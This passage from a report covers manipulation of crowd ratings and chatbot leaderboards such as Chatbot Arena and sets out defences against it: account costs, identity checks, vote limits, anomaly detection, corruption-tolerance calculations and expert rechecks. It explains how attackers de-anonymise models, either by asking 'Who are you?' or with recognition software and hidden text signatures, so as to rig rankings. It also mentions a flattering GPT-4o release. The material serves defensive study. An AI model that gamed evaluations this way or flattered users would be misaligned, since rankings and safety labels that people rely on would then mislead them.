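Such a filter can mislead shoppers even if every published review is honest. If 600 of 1,000 reviews are positive and the company blocks half of the other 400, the positive share rises from 60% to 75%. The payment also covers late deliveries and other complaints, so it doesn't show what the FTC thought the hidden reviews were worth. Shein told the Associated Press that it still disagrees with parts of the FTC's account (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*), and the settlement needs a court's approval.

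The FTC has become more lenient towards companies whose AI tools write reviews. In 2024 it ordered Rytr, an AI writing service, to stop offering its review generator, but it set the order aside in December 2025. According to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, the agency decided that its complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. A business that posts fake reviews can still break the FTC's rule against them, whether a person or AI wrote them. But AI can now produce convincing text at almost no cost, so a review's wording is poor evidence that a customer wrote it.

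The rule may also apply to AI leaderboards. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) says that a site claiming to rank a type of product must clearly disclose if a manufacturer or seller of such products controls it. An AI company that secretly ran a leaderboard of chatbots, including its own, would probably fall under this requirement. The rule is much less likely to cover labels that paid workers give in private, because nobody publishes them as customer reviews. A developer that discards inconvenient safety labels before training a model may therefore be doing what Shein allegedly did without breaking the same rule.

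## Safeguards for a crowd rating scheme, with their costs

Regulators usually punish fake reviews long after readers have relied on them, so the operator of a rating scheme needs its own controls. Each control can make an attack harder to carry out, easier to notice or less harmful, though none keeps out every attacker. Most also burden honest raters.

### What an attack costs

In 2025 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, working with Chatbot Arena's developers, published a formula for comparing controls in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*:

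attack cost = preparation + (accounts needed × cost per account) + (actions × cost per action)

An action is any contest the attacker goes through, whether or not they vote in it. The number of accounts needed is the number of actions divided by the limit per account, rounded up. Preparation means building software that recognises the target model's anonymous answers. The team's software was more than 95% accurate for most of the 22 models tested, and the team estimated that it cost at most $440.

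If a site has no defences, an attacker needs only one account and each action costs almost nothing, so the $440 is nearly the total cost. In the team's simulations, the lowest-ranked of 129 models rose four places after about 24,000 actions, and the fifth-ranked model reached first place after about 206,000.

Suppose an attack takes 20,000 actions and each account costs $5. Without a limit on actions per account, the attacker needs only one account. With a limit of 50, the attacker needs 400 accounts, which adds about $2,000 to the cost of the attack.

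For a site that only checks phone numbers, $5 may be too high an estimate. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* puts the average black-market price of passing a text-message check in the year to July 2025 at $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan. At the American price, 400 accounts would cost $104 if every purchase worked, but some fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large supplier and over 90% with another.

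Neither $104 nor $2,000 would deter a large AI company that expects a high rank to bring in customers. Its task is also easier, because it can log its own model's replies and look for them on the site. It could even ask 400 employees to cast 50 votes each from genuine accounts. The risk of exposure would deter it more, because 400 accounts leave sign-up records and the suppliers or staff involved may talk. A limit on actions therefore keeps out pranksters and makes a company's attack harder to hide.

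### Admitting raters

Identity checks are the main defence against fake-account attacks. X requires people who rate Community Notes to have a phone number from a trusted carrier. Selvam and colleagues estimate that this costs an attacker about $3 a month per account. At that price, casting one rating from each of ten accounts costs $30.50, including labour, and ten ratings are enough to lift some notes over the threshold.

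Stricter identity checks make manipulation more expensive, but they shut out honest people who lack the right documents or don't want to hand them over. Huang's team warns that people may use a site differently once they are no longer anonymous. A safety scheme could then lose the conversations it most needs, such as questions about drugs or self-harm.

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) argue in *Personhood credentials* for tools that show who is a real person online while preserving privacy. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later design study, explains how such a credential works. A person proves their identity once to an issuer, then uses the credential on many sites to show that they are human without revealing who they are. The issuer still has to see the evidence of identity, which in one system is an iris scan. A credential also can't show that its owner is honest, and a manipulator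 could pay real people to rate as instructed.

An operator who doesn't want to turn anyone away can run two leaderboards. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) suggests a trusted one with verified users and changing, curated prompts, alongside an open one where people ask what they like. If a model does much better on the open leaderboard, that is a reason to investigate, though the gap may have an innocent explanation because the two leaderboards have different users and prompts. Splitting the votes also makes both rankings less precise.

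### Assigning items at random

Suppose a pool of 200 raters includes ten fake accounts, and 20 people rate each reply. If raters choose their own items, all ten fakes can rate the same reply and supply half its ratings. If the operator assigns items at random, a reply gets one fake rating on average, and only about 1% of replies get four or more.

X follows the same principle when it requests ratings from contributors to check Community Notes. Selvam and colleagues estimate that asking a random 1% of contributors to rate a note would raise the cost of manipulating it from about $30 to about $3,000.

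An operator who assigns items to raters at random has to pay them, since people who can't choose their items usually expect wages. Random assignment also gives no protection if manipulators make up much of the rater pool.

Arena picks the models, but visitors write the requests, so a manipulator can submit only requests that one model handles well. Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting requests into groups, for example by language, and giving each group equal weight. This limits the effect of many requests in one language, but it also gives a rarely used language as much influence as English, even though a manipulator needs fewer votes to change the result in that language. Manipulators can also skew requests by traits that are harder to spot than language. When the researchers sorted requests by traits such as creativity and mathematical content, skewed requests still raised models by up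 to 14 places.

### Hiding other people's ratings

Hiding the vote tally keeps early votes from influencing later ones, as they did in Muchnik's experiment. This does little harm when raters are paid, but volunteers may lose interest if they never see a result. Raters can still influence each other elsewhere, as the Telegram appeals against Community Notes show.

Leaderboards hide the models' names for a similar reason. On LMArena's video leaderboards, the names appear after two people have voted on a pair of videos, and the site counts only the votes cast before that, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. But users can easily uncover hidden names. Huang's team found that asking "Who are you?" revealed the maker or model family more than 90% of the time for every model in its main comparison. LMArena removes conversations in which users try this, which account for less than 4% of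 votes, but users may still recognize a model by its writing style.

### Limiting volume

A limit per account works only if accounts are hard to get, and it also restricts the most active honest users. Huang's team suggests basing the limit on honest users' behaviour, such as their median number of requests. Half of honest users would reach that limit, so a higher one, such as the 95th percentile, seems better.

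Making each action expensive can be more effective. If a site counted only votes on requests that nobody had used before, an attacker would have to train new recognition software for every request, at about $2.20 each. For 20,000 actions, this would cost $44,000, far more than the accounts. The rule fails if a company has built a hidden signature into its model's text, because it can then recognise the model from any reply. The rule also discards honest votes, since many people ask the same things. LMArena uses a milder version that keeps a limited number of votes on the most repeated requests, which still removes about 10% of all votes.

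Fleisig and colleagues also propose limiting how many contests a person can view without voting, because attackers skip contests until their target appears. Honest visitors also skip when they can't tell which answer is better, so forcing them to choose would add noise.

The scheme also needs to limit how many models a company may enter. Fleisig and colleagues tested a scoring rule that gives less weight to wins by weak models. Under this rule, the largest gain from adding strategically chosen entries fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.7 places to 2.8. A cap on the number of similar models is simpler, but someone has to decide which models are similar.

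### Detecting coordinated patterns

Huang's team proposes a statistical test that compares each account's votes with those of past honest users. It flags an account if fewer than 1% of honest voting records would look that unusual. The test caught simulated attackers who always voted for their target and voted at random in other contests. It missed attackers who followed the public ranking in those other contests, because their votes looked normal.

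Even with a 1% false alarm rate, the test would flag about 4,800 honest people if it were run on all 477,322 users in the team's data. If it also caught all 400 accounts in the illustrative attack, 92% of the flagged accounts would still belong to honest people. A flag should therefore lead to a closer look or a temporary hold on the votes, and the person should be able to appeal.

To catch attackers who copy the ranking, the team suggests adding random errors to the published scores. An attacker who follows the false ranking will then vote differently from honest users. More error catches more attackers but makes the public ranking less accurate. This seems a bad tradeoff for safety scores, because the errors might lead a customer to choose a more dangerous model.

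Detection works better when accounts are expensive. An attacker must then either reuse accounts on many items, which leaves an increasingly obvious pattern, or pay for new ones each time. But Fleisig and colleagues caution that manipulation is hard to detect if a group shares the work or if its members vote honestly most of the time.

### Delaying publication

Early results are noisy, and a small attack can change them. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena lists a model only once it has at least 1,000 votes. At 1,000 votes, a rating's standard error is still about 11 points, more than the seven-point gap between the top two chat models in November. Arena now also publishes the best and worst ranks that are consistent with the uncertainty in each model's rating, which discourages readers from making too much of small gaps.

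The same policy partly addresses selective publication. Once Arena starts testing a publicly released model, the developer can't stop the test, and Arena publishes the score. But developers can still withdraw unreleased models.

A safety scheme should delay "safe" labels longer than "unsafe" ones, because a late "safe" label only slows a developer down, while a late "unsafe" label leaves people exposed to the danger. An operator can issue a provisional warning as soon as a few raters object and hold back "safe" until it has finished its checks. Attackers can exploit quick warnings by objecting to a competitor's replies, so somebody has to review those warnings within days. Delaying "safe" labels also doesn't stop attackers who are willing to wait.

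### How many forged votes a claim can withstand

An operator can collect votes until a result would survive a stated amount of fraud, instead of stopping at a fixed number of votes. In *Certified Corruption Budgets*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) show how to calculate the amount of fraud a claim can survive, which they call its corruption tolerance. Suppose model A has 3,300 wins and 2,700 losses against model B, or 55% of 6,000 votes.

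1. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on A in every contest. With a bet size of 0.1, each win multiplies the gambler's money by 1.05 and each loss multiplies it by 0.95. A tie changes nothing.
2. If A is never more likely to win than B, the gambler can't expect a profit. The chance that $1 ever grows to $20 is then at most 1 in 20, which is the 5% error level.
3. The actual votes turn $1 into 1.05^3,300 × 0.95^2,700, or about $6 billion. That is 300 million times the $20 needed.
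4. A forged win can multiply the money by at most 1.05. Dividing 300 million by 1.05 again and again takes 400 steps before the next one would bring it below 1.

The operator can therefore publish that A has had an advantage over B unless somebody forged more than 400 of the votes. The method produces a false statement of this kind at most 5% of the time, even if attackers watch every update and cast all their votes in one burst. If A and B were evenly matched and luck played no part, it would take 600 forged wins to create this lead. The limit is 400 because luck could account for part of the lead.

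Altering an honest vote does more damage than adding a forged one. Turning a loss into a win replaces a factor of 0.95 with 1.05, which multiplies the money by 1.105, so the same claim withstands only 195 altered votes. This lower limit applies if an insider can edit the records or if a rater can be bribed after answering.

The tolerance also depends on the bet size, which the operator has to choose before seeing the votes. With a bet of 0.2, the tolerance in the example would be 283. Khosravi and Huo run 14 bet sizes at once and combine them, so they don't rely on one guess. They also adjust for selection, so if A were the best of 27 private variants, its tolerance in the example would fall from 400 to 332.

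Khosravi and Huo applied the method to 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. Claims about clearly separated models withstood about 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes, or about half as many altered ones. Meta's Llama-3-70B, for example, kept its lead over the smaller Llama-3-8B against 2,056 forged votes out of 14,858. But when the researchers made claims about all pairs at once, they couldn't certify that GPT-4o was ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also simulated bursts of 400 forged votes favoring slightly weaker models. Ordinary confidence intervals, recalculated as votes arrived, supported a false ordering almost every time, while the new method did so about 1% of the time.

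The tolerance is a number of forged votes, and one attacker can cast many of them. If each account can cast 50 votes and the attacker can choose the contest, 400 forged votes need only eight accounts. If the site picks pairs at random, with equal probability, from 190 models, a given pair appears on average once in 17,955 contests, and the attacker needs about seven million actions. The tolerance also covers only direct contests between the two models, but Min and colleagues showed that votes in other contests can change a Bradley-Terry ranking.

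The method works much better for comparisons with thousands of votes than for labels with a few ratings. If 15 of 20 raters call a reply unsafe, no fixed bet size turns $1 into $20, so the method gives the label no tolerance for forged votes. More importantly, the calculation treats honest votes as correct. If most voters prefer a flattering answer to a safe one, the flattering model's lead may withstand thousands of forged votes. To find errors that honest raters share, the operator needs people who know more than the raters.

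### Checking samples with experts

Suppose a crowd labels 400 replies "safe" but 20 of them are dangerous. If specialists recheck 60 of the 400 at random, they will see at least one of the 20 about 96% of the time. They can also estimate the crowd's error rate from this sample. If they find no errors in the 60, the true rate is probably below 5%.

Each reply has only a 15% chance of being in the random sample, so the sample will usually miss any particular mistake, including a single label changed by an attacker. The operator should also send specialists the close votes and every reply on subjects that lay people judge badly, such as medicines and chemicals.

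These checks are slow and expensive. Specialists can also be wrong, and their checks can settle only questions of fact. The checks are also useless if nobody acts on them, as when OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' doubts.

### Correcting published results

Some errors will get through, so the operator needs a routine for correcting them. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records several corrections. In May 2026 Arena found that voters in one kind of contest favoured the model shown on the left, and also models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies in the conversation. It adjusted its calculations for both biases. In July it recalculated one Claude model's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

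In October Arena replaced a score for agents' use of command-line tools, because the old one measured how quickly an agent recovered from errors and gave no credit for avoiding them. Many models' scores shifted. The reason is sensible, but outsiders need a way to check that such changes don't favour Arena's customers. Arena promised to publish past scores recalculated with the new method. It also publishes its dated leaderboard history, so anyone can compare scores before and after a change.

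Corrections don't reach everyone who relied on the original rating. A customer may already have bought the model, and correcting a label in a dataset doesn't change a model trained on the old label. Each release of a safety dataset therefore needs a version number and a list of changed labels, so that developers can judge whether to retrain.

### Openness and secrecy

Outside researchers found many of the weaknesses described so far by using data that operators had published, and attackers can use the same data. Selvam and colleagues estimate that it costs at most $20 to process the text of every Community Note in order to predict how X's model will score new ones. X withholds new ratings for 48 hours, so attackers have to predict scores they could otherwise look up, but the predictions were accurate enough for simulated accounts to take up positions on both sides.

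Secrecy would not have prevented the worst problems on Arena. The companies that tested private variants already knew about the practice, and the public didn't until Singh and colleagues' audit. Arena has published its ranking code but only a fraction of its data, so outsiders can check its method more easily than a particular score.

An operator should publish the question, the instructions, the aggregation rule, the number of ratings it removed and why, and, after a delay, the individual ratings with code numbers in place of raters' names. It can keep the known-answer items, the exact alarm thresholds and the list of suspected accounts private, and let an independent auditor inspect them. The individual ratings can still identify raters. If a pool contains only one Indigenous woman over 60, anyone who knows she took part can find her ratings from her age group, gender and ethnicity. The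 operator may therefore have to merge small groups before publishing, but merging makes it harder for outsiders to study how those groups voted.

### An acceptance checklist

Anyone deciding whether to rely on a set of crowd safety ratings can ask these questions. If the operator can't answer one, the reader should assume the answer is no.

- Did raters beat chance on items with known answers, for each kind of danger?
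- Do the results show who the raters were and how different groups voted?
- Did raters answer before seeing anyone else's rating, on items they had not chosen?
- Did the operator fix the aggregation rule and the grounds for removing ratings in advance?
- Has the operator estimated how many false ratings would change the result, and what they would cost?
- Did specialists recheck a random sample of the "safe" labels, and did the operator publish the error rate?
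- Does a dated log show every correction and change of method?

### A worked plan for 500 chatbot replies

The numbers in this plan are illustrative. Specialists judge 50 replies about medicines, chemicals and similar subjects. The crowd's labels determine the ratings of the rest, but only after the checks in the table.

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Raters | 200, half from each of two recruitment companies |
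| Work per rater | 50 of the 500 replies at random, 20 known-answer items and 20 repeats, taking about an hour |
| Ratings per reply | 20 |
| Labels | "Unsafe" with 10 or more "unsafe" votes, "disputed" with 6 to 9, "safe" with 5 or fewer |
| Specialist checks | Two specialists for each of the 50 direct cases, all disputed replies and 60 random "safe" ones |
| First alarm | The two companies' raters differ by more than 8 points in how often they answer "unsafe" |
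| Second alarm | Specialists find 3 or more dangerous replies among the 60 |
| Publication | Warnings at once, marked provisional; "safe" labels after all checks |

At $20 an hour, the raters cost $4,000. If the crowd calls 30 of the other 450 replies disputed and 400 safe, the specialists have 140 replies to check. If two specialists each spend six minutes on every reply, they need 28 hours in total, which costs $4,200 at $150 an hour. The whole plan costs $8,200, or about $16 per reply, not counting the operator's own staff time.

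The threshold for the first alarm is about three standard errors if raters vary in strictness as much as in the earlier budget example, so only a large attack or a serious difference in recruitment will set it off. If ten of one company's 100 raters always answered "safe", and honest raters answered "unsafe" 20% of the time, the gap between the two groups would be only two percentage points. When the alarm goes off, the operator holds the results and compares the two groups' known-answer scores, instructions and payment records.

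The second alarm stops the release of all "safe" labels until the operator finds the cause. It goes off about 1% of the time if 1% of the 400 "safe" replies are dangerous, and about 96% of the time if 10% are. Even one dangerous reply in the sample is a reason to recheck every reply on the same subject.

The plan copes well with a few hostile raters. Suppose 20 people rate a dangerous reply, four of them always answer "safe", and 80% of honest people would call it unsafe. The reply gets at least ten "unsafe" votes about 97% of the time, and otherwise it is almost always labelled "disputed" and sent to specialists. A danger that few people recognise is harder to catch. If only 30% of honest raters see it, the crowd labels the reply "safe" about 42% of the time, which is why replies about medicines and chemicals go directly to specialists.
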